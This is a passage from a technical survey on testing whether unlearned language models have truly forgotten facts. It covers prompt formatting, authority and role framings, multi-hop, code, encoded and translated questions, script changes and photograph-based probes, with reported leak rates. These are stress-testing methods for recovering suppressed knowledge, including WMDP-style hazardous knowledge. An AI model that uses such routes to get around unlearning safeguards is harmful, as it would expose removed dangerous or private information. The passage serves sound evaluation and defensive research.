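Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. That increase multiplies accuracy by 18.5, so the starting accuracy was at most 5.4%. If the items had four options, a model that always gave a valid letter should have scored about 25% by guessing. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting the model to reply with a letter again. Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

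The scoring rule can change the result even when the tester reads probabilities. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares a rule that picks the answer letter with the highest probability and a rule that picks the option whose full text has the highest average log-probability. After brief further training, an unlearned model regained the original model's accuracy under the letter rule but not under the text rule. A tester should choose the rule in advance and preferably report results under both.

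Varying the layout of each question is also worthwhile, since it takes little work. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses six layouts for each multiple-choice question, with changes such as different line breaks or a stronger reminder that "I don't know" is an option.

### Changing the text around the question

Jang and colleagues tested models unlearned with eight methods by changing how WMDP questions were presented. They placed unrelated English, Latin or Hindi text before each question, leaving the question itself unchanged. They also rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, removed technical terms or replaced them with variables.

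ELM was the method that clearly failed, as its accuracy rose to 57.3% when Hindi text was placed before the English question. That restores about 78% of the original model's advantage over the 25% chance level. With the Hindi text there, classifiers could also find the answers in the model's internal activity, so the knowledge was still in the model. The researchers do not know why Hindi text had this effect, but they suggest that the way it splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

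RMU, PullBack & proJect, and Representation Rerouting held up under all the changes and kept the models' general ability close to the original. Four other methods also held up, but their models scored lower on a general knowledge test: Tamper Attack Resistance, GradDiff, Representation Noising, and RMU combined with adversarial training. Some of their resistance may come from this wider loss of ability.

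These results cover only multiple-choice questions, mainly on one topic. Gupta and colleagues tested four methods by letting models answer freely about TOFU's invented authors. They found that RMU leaked more than NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, a method that penalises the true answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

Gupta and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the smallest TOFU forget set. They asked every question using eight suites of English prompts. Some suites changed the form of the question, and others surrounded it with a role, a claim of authority or a hypothetical setting. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it gave, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

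| Model | Forget quality on ordinary questions | Average leak rate | Range across suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |
| Original model | – | 87.5% | – |

TOFU's forget quality score is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with a reference model. SimNPO scored close to the maximum of 1 but still leaked on three-quarters of prompts. The score may be high partly because this forget set has only 40 questions, too few for the test to detect much of a difference between the models.

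The suite closest to a direct question produced leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, above the overall average for three of the four methods, so elaborate prompts alone do not explain the leaks.

The rates are also hard to convert into residual access, because Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a reference model. A reference model would produce some leaks under this rule, since a guess can match part of an answer and the threshold is low. NPO's residual access would be 0.81 if the reference model's leak rate were 10%, and 0.47 if it were 60%. Both figures are far from zero, but they would lead to quite different judgements of the method. The judge is also fallible, and agreed with a human on seven of ten replies.

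In Gupta and colleagues' tests, multiple choice had the lowest leak rate for every method. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that forgetting carried over poorly to that format, but the two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues measured the probability of the correct letter, while Gupta and colleagues used a judge to check for the content of a full reference answer. Gupta and colleagues also don't report the original model's leak rate for each suite, and it may have scored low on multiple choice before any unlearning.

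A tester cannot rely only on leaky questions found on someone else's model, because a prompt that recovered a fact from one unlearned model was a poor guide to what would work on another. Gupta and colleagues found that leakage scores for any two methods had a correlation of at most 0.29 across the same 320 pairs of question and suite. The same questions translated into seven other languages leaked far less often, though that test used a different scoring rule.

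There is less evidence on real dialogue, where the request builds up over several turns. Jang and colleagues recast single questions as conversations, and Gupta and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work. In a basic test, the tester could name the person in one turn, discuss something from the retain set in the next, and then ask "And where was she born?", which avoids both the name and the usual wording. The earlier turns must not supply the answer, and the tester should run the same dialogue about retained people to check that the model can tell who the pronoun refers to.

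### Asking through code

Developers use language models to write programs and fill in structured data, so code is an obvious route to test, but there is little direct evidence about it. Searches found no published tests that ask for removed facts inside code or JSON (a common format for structured data), or that test removed programming knowledge in a second programming language, though some may exist. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) described unlearning for code generation as largely unexplored.

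Related work mostly measures whether a model still reproduces particular code or can still program. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, to try to remove a model's coding ability, then tested the model on others from the set. One method, RMU, cut the share solved from 69% to 21% and left its mathematics score unchanged. Another method cut the share solved to 7%, but the mathematics score fell from 74% to 55%. These results do not show whether the model could still solve the same problems in JavaScript.

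Code also makes it easy to mistake damage to the model for forgetting. *UNBIND* (2026) compares fourteen existing methods, several of which made the model reproduce less of the target code but also removed much of its ability on unrelated programming tasks. Another common fault in studies of code unlearning, according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), is choosing the examples to forget without checking whether the model would have produced them before unlearning.

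A tester can build a harmless version with invented people, such as TOFU's authors:

1. Choose facts with short, exact answers, such as a birth year or a city. Take some from the forget set and some from the retain set, and write others about new invented people whom the model has never met.
2. Write each fact as a plain question, as a JSON record with one empty field, and as a short program that must return the fact. Keep the name and the correct answer the same in all three.
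3. For encoded text, ask for the answer with its letters reversed or in a simple standard encoding.
4. Run everything on the original model. Keep a form only if the model does clearly better on the forget-set facts than on the never-learned ones.
5. After unlearning, read the value from the JSON field, decode the encoded answer or run the program, and compare the result with the correct answer. Count broken code separately.

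The retain-set facts show whether the unlearned model can still complete a record, and the never-learned facts show how often it guesses correctly. Step 4 matters most for encoded answers, because a small model may be unable to reverse a word even when it knows the fact. The nearest published evidence is from Ye and colleagues, who tested spelled-out answers. Forgetting carried over poorly to these answers on the Llama model, which is a good reason to include encoded answers in the test.

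To test programming knowledge, the tester can use an invented software library as the target. The tester trains the model on documentation for the library's functions in both Python and JavaScript, and puts a second invented library in the retain set. After applying unlearning with only the Python examples, the tester asks the model about the same functions in JavaScript. The questions should concern a detail that both versions share, such as the name of an option, so that the correct answer is the same in both languages. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* concerns outdated function calls, which would be a harmless real-world target, but many of these calls exist in only one programming language and so cannot be used for this comparison.

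### Asking indirectly

A *multi-hop* question requires the model to combine two or more facts. The direct question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" requires one fact, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" requires two because the model must first identify the book. *Breaking Chains* (2024), an early study of whether removed knowledge can return through multi-hop questions, erased single facts and scored direct and multi-hop questions separately.

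Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions from the model's own knowledge. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person, break its replies into triples of subject, relation and object, and then ask about each new name, building a network of linked facts. They turn paths through the network into questions and keep only those the original model can answer. With their settings, a network three steps deep had about 140 entries on average. They need to build it only once for each person and model, and can then use it to test any number of unlearning methods.

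Shah and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with well-known people as targets. Averaged over the methods, the unlearned models correctly answered 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. The original model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.2% to 84.1%, so the unlearned models kept 20%, 28% and 40% of the original accuracy. The increase with each added step held for all twelve methods. The study had no reference model, so part of the increase could be because longer questions contain more clues for guessing the answer.

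They suggest an explanation based on which layers the model uses to identify each name. Using a tool that translates internal activity into words, they found that the original model mostly identified the answer to a one-step question in its middle layers. On a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning on direct questions may disrupt the middle layers but leave the later ones able to supply the author. This is still a hypothesis because they analyzed the original model, not what unlearning had changed.

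Replacing the intermediate name with an alias raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 27.0% to 29.4%. The increase was small but appeared with every method. Prompting the models to solve the questions step by step made almost no difference.

Multi-hop tests can also miss leaks. If unlearning Stephen King damages the model's knowledge that Jack Torrance is in *The Shining*, the model will fail the two-step question even if it still knows who wrote the book. Such damage is a real risk, because accuracy on facts one step away from the target fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%. A tester should ask about each linking fact separately and set aside any question whose link the unlearned model no longer knows.

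Damage of this kind may partly explain why Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, got less uniform results. They tested six methods on three models, and the models showed more forgetting on chain questions than on direct ones in 8 of the 18 combinations. Their benchmark also covers five other ways of reaching a fact by reasoning. The table gives the fall in accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model on the forget material and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

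| Question type | What the model has to do | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall one fact | 72 | 72 | 59 | 22 |
| Chain | Link one fact to another | 83 | 61 | 64 | 33 |
| Alias | Recognise the subject by another name | 69 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
| Intersection | Find what several subjects share | 75 | 44 | 69 | 88 |
| Rule | Apply a general rule to one case | 77 | 63 | 53 | 7 |
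| Backward | Reason from a consequence that is false | 89 | 27 | 28 | 11 |
| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 33 | 31 | 35 | 81 |

No question type was the hardest for every method. After gradient ascent, the removed knowledge was most accessible through elimination questions, while RMU did well on those and worst on rules. A test with only direct and chain questions would have scored the task vector method at around 60% and missed its 28% on backward questions.

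Some of these differences probably have little to do with knowledge. The unlearning method Attention-Shifting raised accuracy on rule questions by 55% and on backward questions by 44%, compared with the original Llama model. Unlearning cannot have taught the model new facts, so it must have changed how the model handles such questions. Elimination questions are also easier to guess because they offer a short list of candidates. Qian and colleagues compare their results only with the original model's, so they cannot distinguish guesses from retained knowledge.

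*GONE* (2026) requires indirect questions to be natural and unambiguous, to stay under a word limit and never to contain the answer. Qian and colleagues also hide the name that links the facts. They then have one language model split each question into single steps, to confirm that it needs the intended facts, and a second model check that only one answer is correct.

### When an inferred answer counts as a leak

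A model can answer an indirect question by recalling the removed fact or by inferring the answer from facts it was meant to keep. Suppose the removed fact is that an invented novelist writes in Norwegian, and the retain set includes the facts that she grew up in Oslo and has a Norwegian publisher. A model not trained on the removed fact would probably still answer "Norwegian".

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) counts it against the unlearning if the removed fact can be inferred from related facts the model retains. The researchers collected these related facts, along with the model's confidence in each, and had a strong language model judge whether the removed fact followed from them. It often did, even when the model's confidence in the related facts was low. *DUSK* (2025) instead aims to match the reference model, so knowledge that also appears in retained documents should survive, while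 the forget documents' exact wording and unique information should be removed.

Whether a correct inference counts as a leak depends on the claim, as it does for facts in both the forget set and the retain set. If the claim is that the model matches the reference, it should infer the novelist's language about as often as the reference does, and preventing this would damage knowledge that the developer promised to keep. If the claim is that users cannot get the fact, a correct inference is a leak, and the developer must add the supporting facts to the forget set or narrow the claim. The tester should decide whether inferences count as leaks before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to explain every leak as an inference.

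Under the first claim, residual access already accounts for inference. Suppose the original model names the right language 98% of the time, the reference model 70% and the unlearned model 72%. Residual access is then (0.72 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.07, so inference could explain nearly all the correct answers. But nothing in the retain set points to the novelist's exact date of birth. If the original model scored 98% on that question, the reference model 1% and the unlearned model 40%, residual access would be 0.40, and inference would not be a plausible explanation.

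A tester who has no reference model can estimate the inference rate directly. The tester invents a second novelist, puts the same supporting facts about her into the prompt, and asks a model that has never learned about either woman which language the new novelist writes in. The share of "Norwegian" answers is approximately how often a model can infer the language from the supporting facts alone.

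Some questions, such as elimination and multiple-choice items, supply part of the answer. The scoring instructions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tell the judge to consider what the model contributed, so a reply that only repeats a detail from the question does not count as a leak.

An answer can also be correct but broader than the target. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in. This suggests the model used the nationality, but the continent is easy to guess and does not reveal the country. For a privacy claim about a person's home town, naming only the country might be acceptable, but naming the district would not. The tester can record such answers separately and count them as leaks only if the claim covers the broader fact.

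## Testing other languages and scripts

A translated question asks for the same fact in almost entirely different tokens, so it can reveal unlearning that suppressed only the original wording. As with any other route, the tester first has to check that the model could answer the question in each language before the unlearning.

### How a fact learned in one language reaches others

Knowledge learned in one language carries over unevenly to others. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned a set of facts in English only. Before any unlearning, it scored 97 on questions in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese.

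Studies of models' internal activity suggest why knowledge spreads at all. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) concludes that models turn equivalent questions into a shared internal form and convert it into a particular language only in the later layers. By changing a small set of features in the final layers, the researchers could switch the output language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) asks whether the internal vector for a fact is the sum of a content part and a language part:

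h("capital of Canada") = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h("hoofdstad van Canada") = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

If so, a blend of the English and Dutch vectors should still produce Ottawa. The researchers blended pairs of vectors like these and found little change in accuracy.

However, *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that the language of a question affects a model's internal processing as well as the wording of its reply. GPT and Gemini models answered questions more accurately in their original language than in English translation. So even if languages share the stored content, unlearning in English may leave it accessible through another language.

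Reading a question and writing an answer also seem to be separate steps. The *Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor*, the benchmark in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measures them separately. The researchers trained three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) on TOFU's invented facts, using one language at a time. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. The models could handle questions in far more languages than they could answer in.

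If a model fails a test in which both the questions and answers are in Hindi, the tester cannot tell whether the fact is gone or the model could never express it in Hindi. The tester can distinguish these possibilities by adding Hindi questions with English answers, and the reverse.

### Results across 174 language-script pairs

The Tensor's 174 language-script pairs cover 18 scripts. The researchers class 27 pairs as high-resource (plenty of training text exists), 46 as medium and 101 as low. They taught each of the three models in 27 languages separately, which gave 81 original models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each original model, in the language it had been taught in, which gave 243 unlearned models. Another 44 unlearned models came from versions of Tiny Aya taught in three languages at once, for a total of 287.

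The three methods were SimNPO, representation misdirection (RMU) and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the original and reference models that each method closed. At 100, the model matches the reference and residual access is 0.

| Measure (%) | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
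| Gap closed in the taught language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Gap closed with only the question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Gap closed with question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% of the gap closed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

All three methods look close to perfect in the taught language. RMU matched the reference there but left three-quarters of the original access in its worst language. GradDiff's 110.5 means its average score in other languages fell below that of a model never taught the facts, which suggests some damage. Yet about a quarter of the access remained in its worst language, so the average does not show that GradDiff removed too much in some languages and too little in others.

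The worst-language figures need some caution. Depending on the model, between 36 and 117 of the 173 other languages were open when both question and answer changed language. The highest of so many scores will be partly chance, especially as a language could qualify with a gap of only 0.05 between the original and reference models. Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 RMU models, which is too regular to be noise. No language was the worst for more than five of the 70 SimNPO models, so chance may explain more of SimNPO's figure of 49.2.

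English was the worst language for 10 of the 70 RMU models. These models had learned and unlearned the facts in some other language, so a tester should include English even when the developer did not use it. For each of the three methods, Russian and Simplified Chinese were among the languages that were most often the worst.

Most of these models had learned each fact in only one language, but facts about well-known people usually appear in training data in many languages. To approximate this, the researchers taught each of nine models the same facts in six languages. After they applied SimNPO in one language, residual access in the other five averaged 0.72 to 0.88, depending on the model and the set of languages. Unlearning in English worked best for eight of the nine models, but it still left residual access of 0.64 to 0.77. Tests on models taught only in English may therefore overstate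 how far forgetting would spread for real knowledge.

### Hindi in two scripts

An unlearned fact can remain accessible when only the script changes. In one of the Tensor's examples, the researchers applied unlearning using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with answers in Devanagari, Hindi's own script. They then asked the model which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in.

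| Script of the question | Probability of the correct answer before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

A tester who used only Latin letters would conclude that the model had lost the fact. In Devanagari, the model still assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.955, which is 97% of the original 0.984. The paper gives no reference score for this question, but the choice of reference has little effect on residual access. A reference of 0.10 gives (0.955 − 0.10) / (0.984 − 0.10) = 0.97, and a reference of 0.50 gives 0.94.

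The correct answer was the same Devanagari text in both tests, so if the unlearning had only made those answer tokens improbable, the second probability would have collapsed too. The suppression must therefore depend on the form of the question.

The example is typical of the larger experiment, which covered 318 facts about 20 authors in 16 runs, using two model families and training in each script. Unlearning reduced the answer's probability much more when the test used the same script as the training. The extra reduction averaged 6.05 nats (a factor of roughly 420) for SimNPO and 8.26 nats (roughly 3,900) for RMU, compared with at least 6.2 nats in the Abera example. All the runs stopped after 100 training steps instead of at a matched level of forgetting, and they cover only one language.

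### Unlearning in one language and testing in another

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Latin-letter versions of the Hindi and Chinese. They later named this set *cTOFU*. They unlearned the 10% forget set in one version and tested the model in the others. A model passed if TOFU's forget quality score, a p-value, was above 0.1.

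Most of their results come from their own method, UNLEARN. It trains one layer at a time to find a small change to the weights that captures the forget-set facts. It then removes the directions this change shares with related tasks and subtracts the rest from the model's weights. The table gives the p-values for Llama 3, with passes in bold.

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi (Devanagari) | Hindi (Latin letters) |
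|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.257** | **0.197** | **0.249** | 0.040 | **0.174** |
| Spanish | **0.182** | **0.271** | **0.193** | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | **0.216** | **0.195** | **0.284** | below 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | **0.154** | 0.090 |

Forgetting spread among the three European languages but mostly did not spread to or from Hindi written in Devanagari. It spread more readily in both directions when the Hindi was written in Latin letters. When Lizzo and Heck made the model unlearn in Latin-script Hindi, the English p-value was 0.112, which narrowly passed, compared with 0.002 after unlearning in Devanagari.

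Lizzo and Heck also found that forgetting spread better from English to other languages than from those languages to English. They suggest this is because English made up a larger share of the training data. In Llama 3 and Aya 23, the p-value was higher from English than to English for all ten language pairs. Some differences are tiny, such as 0.197 against 0.182 for Spanish, and a p-value does not measure how much knowledge remains, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single pair. A third model, Mixtral, showed the reverse for Chinese, but it could barely answer in Chinese to begin with.

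The script barrier was weaker here than in the Tensor. After unlearning in Devanagari, Aya 23 passed in Latin letters and Llama 3 narrowly failed. The difference in methods may be the reason, since UNLEARN subtracts a weight change, while SimNPO and RMU train the model on particular questions. The two studies also scored forgetting differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

The results for other methods are harder to interpret. Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail to carry forgetting across languages, but on the multilingual models none of the six alternatives passed even when unlearning and testing were both in English. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is more useful as a test case because on Llama 3 it came fairly close to passing in English, with a p-value of 0.029, but reached only about 10⁻¹³ in Spanish.

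Applying UNLEARN in English also lowered Llama 3's general score by 3% in English, 14% in Spanish and 31% in Hindi written in Devanagari. A tester needs retain-set questions in every tested language, because a model that has become worse at Hindi will also seem to have forgotten more in Hindi.

### Separating shared weights from language-specific ones

Lizzo and Heck's evidence for a shared component of knowledge, plus a smaller one for each language, comes from an experiment with the same method:

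1. They ran the first stages of UNLEARN separately in each language. This gave a set of directions in the model's weights that carried the target facts in that language.
2. They took the overlap between these sets as the shared subspace. What remained of each set, at right angles to the shared part, was that language's residual.
3. They removed either the shared subspace or one residual, then tested every language.

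Removing the shared subspace caused forgetting in every language, but the models kept most of their general ability. Removing one language's residual mainly affected that language, in which the models also lost a modest amount of general ability.

The first result follows partly from how the researchers defined the shared subspace, as whatever the languages had in common. The second is more informative for testing, because it means a developer can make a fact inaccessible in one language by removing only a small part specific to that language, leaving the shared content in place for all the others. A tester working only in that language could not distinguish this from real removal.

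The experiment shows that such a division is possible with one method and a handful of languages, but leaves open which part gradient ascent or NPO would change.

### Requests for every language and requests for one

Some removal requests might apply to only one language, for instance because of a law or a cultural concern where people speak it. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLLPU, a benchmark for both these requests and those that apply across languages. It covers ten languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai.

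The facts concern real events after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so that model's training data is unlikely to include them. The benchmark pairs each fact to forget with a similar fact to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, or the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 such pairs in all ten languages, then applied unlearning in each language in turn.

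For 500 pairs, the aim was to remove the fact everywhere. The table gives the average word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the source language and then for the other nine languages.

| Model | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Reference | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
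| GradDiff | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.74 / 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues describe forgetting across languages as incomplete because scores are higher in the other nine languages than in the source language. Compared with the reference model, however, every method removed too much knowledge on average, even in languages it had not used. SimNPO's residual access in the other nine languages is −0.08.

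NPO and SimNPO preserved the facts to be kept when tested in the source language, where the training included them, but scores on those facts fell by about half in other languages. This suggests that part of the apparent forgetting in other languages was broader damage to related knowledge.

These results seem to conflict with the Tensor's, where unlearning in one of six taught languages left most of the access through the others intact. The likely explanation is that training stopped at different points. The Tensor stopped after closing 95% of the gap in the source language, while Shao and colleagues' models had gone well past the reference. Heavier training can make forgetting spread to other languages, but in their models it also erased many unrelated facts.

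The averages also obscure individual leaks, and a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other. With GradDiff, unlearning in Bengali left an English score of 0.519, while unlearning in English left a Bengali score of 0.009. If the reference model's English score is near its average of 0.21, residual access from Bengali to English is about 0.56.

For the remaining 300 pairs, the model was supposed to lose the fact in one language and keep it in the other nine. Shao and colleagues present this as a test of control rather than deletion, since anyone could ask in another language and translate the reply. They give no reference model, because facts kept in nine languages could return in the tenth.

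None of the six methods tested could remove a fact in some languages while preserving it in others. In the languages where the fact should have survived, word overlap fell from 0.81 to between 0.10 and 0.18. General damage to the model again explains only part of this drop. When SimNPO was used to remove facts in English, a judge model's score for answers in the other nine languages fell from 0.85 to 0.17 on the facts to forget, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 on similar facts to keep. So forgetting in English can spread to the same facts in other languages while largely sparing similar ones, even when the developer does not want it to spread.

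Shao and colleagues also asked questions in one language and told the model to reply in another. For facts meant to be removed everywhere, word overlap fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Scores on facts meant to be kept also fell, so some of the drop reflects the difficulty of switching languages. They conclude that asking and answering in the same language is the stricter test. This held on average, but a few mixed-language pairs, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, still gave relatively high scores.

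### What a leak rate of 2.95% can show

Gupta and colleagues found far fewer leaks across languages than these studies suggest. They translated the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set into seven languages and put them to four unlearned models. They counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.3, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) did. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French and 2.5% in Chinese. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

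The paper does not give the leak rate of the original model or a reference model in any of these languages, and residual access cannot be calculated without both. Its figure of 87.5% for the original model cannot serve as the baseline because it comes from English prompts designed to extract the answers, scored by a judge model. If the reference model would leak on 2% of the German questions, the observed 10% would give a residual access of 0.10 if the original model leaked on 80%, but 0.80 if it leaked on only 12%.

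Results from the Tensor make a low baseline plausible. Of the models it includes, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Gupta and colleagues used, transferred the least knowledge between languages. When question and answer were both in a language other than the taught one, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of only 0.03. The gains for Spanish, French and German were 0.17 to 0.18, while those for Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all below 0.12. Leaks were also most common in German, Spanish and French, as one would expect if the knowledge was barely accessible in the other languages.

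The scoring may have hidden some leaks as well. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether they translated the correct answers before comparing them with the replies. A correct reply in Arabic shares almost no words with an English answer. Some widely used software for measuring word overlap also ignores non-Latin characters, so a reply in Arabic script would score near zero whatever it contained.

Some of the 33 leaks may not be retained knowledge. All four methods had exactly the same leak rate as one another in German, and likewise in Spanish and Chinese. Such different methods would be unlikely to leave the same amount of knowledge in each language, so shared names or easily guessed answers may account for many of the matches.

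The 2.95% figure means that plain translated questions rarely produced text close to the correct answer under this scoring rule. This gives some support to a claim about what users will see, but it does not show that unlearning in English removed the facts in other languages. The sample is also small, so even with no leaks on 40 questions, the true rate in a language could be as high as about 7%. Running the same translated questions on the original model and a reference model would resolve most of this uncertainty with little extra work.

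### Choosing test languages on a budget

Few testers can cover 174 language-script pairs. The most useful languages to test are those the model knows well, where the removed fact is likely to be available, and that differ from the source language, so the forgetting is less likely to reach them. Russian and Chinese fit this description, and in the Tensor the removed knowledge often remained most accessible in those two languages.

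Published results support using several criteria together. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that forgetting spreads more easily between languages that share a script or family, and that the amount of text in the model's original training also matters. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found mostly language-specific forgetting, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. The amount of training text is a poor guide by itself because, in *μ²-Bench* (2026), Qwen2.5 generally forgot more in high-resource languages, but Gemma 3 showed no such consistent pattern.

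A tester can start by asking the original and reference models about 50 facts in each of perhaps 20 languages, using machine translation. This does not require the unlearned model, and it removes the languages that were never open. If the developer unlearned in English, a reasonable final set would then be:

- a close relative of English, such as German or French, where a leak would mean that forgetting had hardly spread at all
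- Russian and Chinese
- Hindi or another language that people write in two scripts, tested in both
- a lower-resource language or a regional variety, such as Swahili or Levantine Arabic, if the first step showed it was open
- any language that the claim names, or that many of the model's users or the people in the forget set speak

If the unlearning used a language other than English, English should replace one of these languages. Each language needs two versions of each question, one with the answer in that language and one with the answer in the source language. For six languages and 100 facts, that makes 1,200 questions for each model, or 3,600 for the original, reference and unlearned models together. Checking the translations will probably cost more than running the models.

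If the number of questions is fixed, testing more languages means testing fewer facts in each. If the true leak rate is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 facts and 8 with 25. Testers who want to make claims about particular languages need 100 facts in each. Those searching for leaks can spread the questions over more languages, then retest the worst ones with new facts, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be above the true rate.

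## Testing images and speech in models that answer in text

Most published tests of the picture and speech routes use *vision-language models*, which accept pictures and text and reply in text. The results conflict, partly because "with an image" can describe two different kinds of test.

### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model processes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. To handle pictures, it needs a *vision encoder*, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors describing its parts, and a connector that passes this information on. Three connector designs are common, and Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested one model of each:

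- **Projection (LLaVA-1.5).** A small network converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. They then join the sequence alongside the typed question.
- **Query transformer (InstructBLIP).** An intermediate network condenses any picture into 32 vectors, and only these reach the language model.
- **Cross-attention (IDEFICS).** The picture's vectors stay outside the sequence. Extra layers throughout the language model bring in information from them as it processes the text.

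Unlearning can change the encoder, the connector, the language model, or several of these. If it changes only the connector, the model may fail every image-based question about a person but still answer text-only questions about them.

A tester can use two kinds of picture. The first is a photograph of the subject, which replaces the name in a typed question. The model has to recognise the subject and then recall the fact, so this tests whether forgetting depends on the name. The second is a picture of the written question, including the name, which the model has to read. This tests whether forgetting depends on typed tokens. A good result on one test is little evidence about how the model will do on the other.

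### Unlearning with text and testing with photographs

The best-controlled evidence on photographs comes from UNLINK-VL, the benchmark with the Taylor Swift example. Liu and colleagues trained models to unlearn facts about 250 people, places and works, using either written passages or the same passages with a picture attached and a phrase such as "the person in the picture" in place of the name. They tested each unlearned model with both typed questions and picture questions, which gives four combinations of training and test format.

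The table shows results for negative preference optimisation (NPO) on Qwen3-VL-8B when training could adjust every weight. It gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning, and each fall as a share of the original accuracy.

| Unlearned with | Tested with | Forget set | Fall | Retain set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 41% | 82.3 → 67.4 | 18% |
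| Text | Picture | 82.6 → 71.0 | 14% | 80.8 → 68.9 | 15% |
| Picture | Picture | 82.6 → 45.2 | 45% | 80.8 → 66.1 | 18% |
| Picture | Text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 26% | 82.3 → 69.8 | 15% |

Text unlearning had about a third as much effect on picture questions as on typed ones (14% against 41%). Picture unlearning had more than half as much effect on typed questions as on picture ones (26% against 45%). The two kinds of training were about equally strong on the input type they used, so a difference in strength explains little of the difference in how much carried over.

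After text unlearning, accuracy on picture questions fell by 14% for the targets and by 15% for the retain set, the subjects the model was supposed to keep. The small drop on the targets may therefore be general damage rather than targeted forgetting. Liu and colleagues ran four methods, each with full training and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In all eight cases, text unlearning lowered picture accuracy on the targets by at most 3 percentage points more than on the retain set. Picture unlearning lowered typed accuracy more on the targets than on the retain set in every case, and by over 7 points in six of them. The retain set consists of subjects related to the targets, so some of its losses could be forgetting that spread too far, but that would apply to both text and picture unlearning.

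The pattern also held for Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times as large. With LoRA and NPO, text unlearning cut typed accuracy by 24% and picture accuracy by 8%. Picture unlearning cut picture accuracy by 27% and typed accuracy by 17%.

Even more knowledge remained accessible when questions both used pictures and required two linked facts. After text unlearning with full NPO on the 8B model, accuracy on these questions fell only from 66.9% to 61.8%, a relative drop of about 8%.

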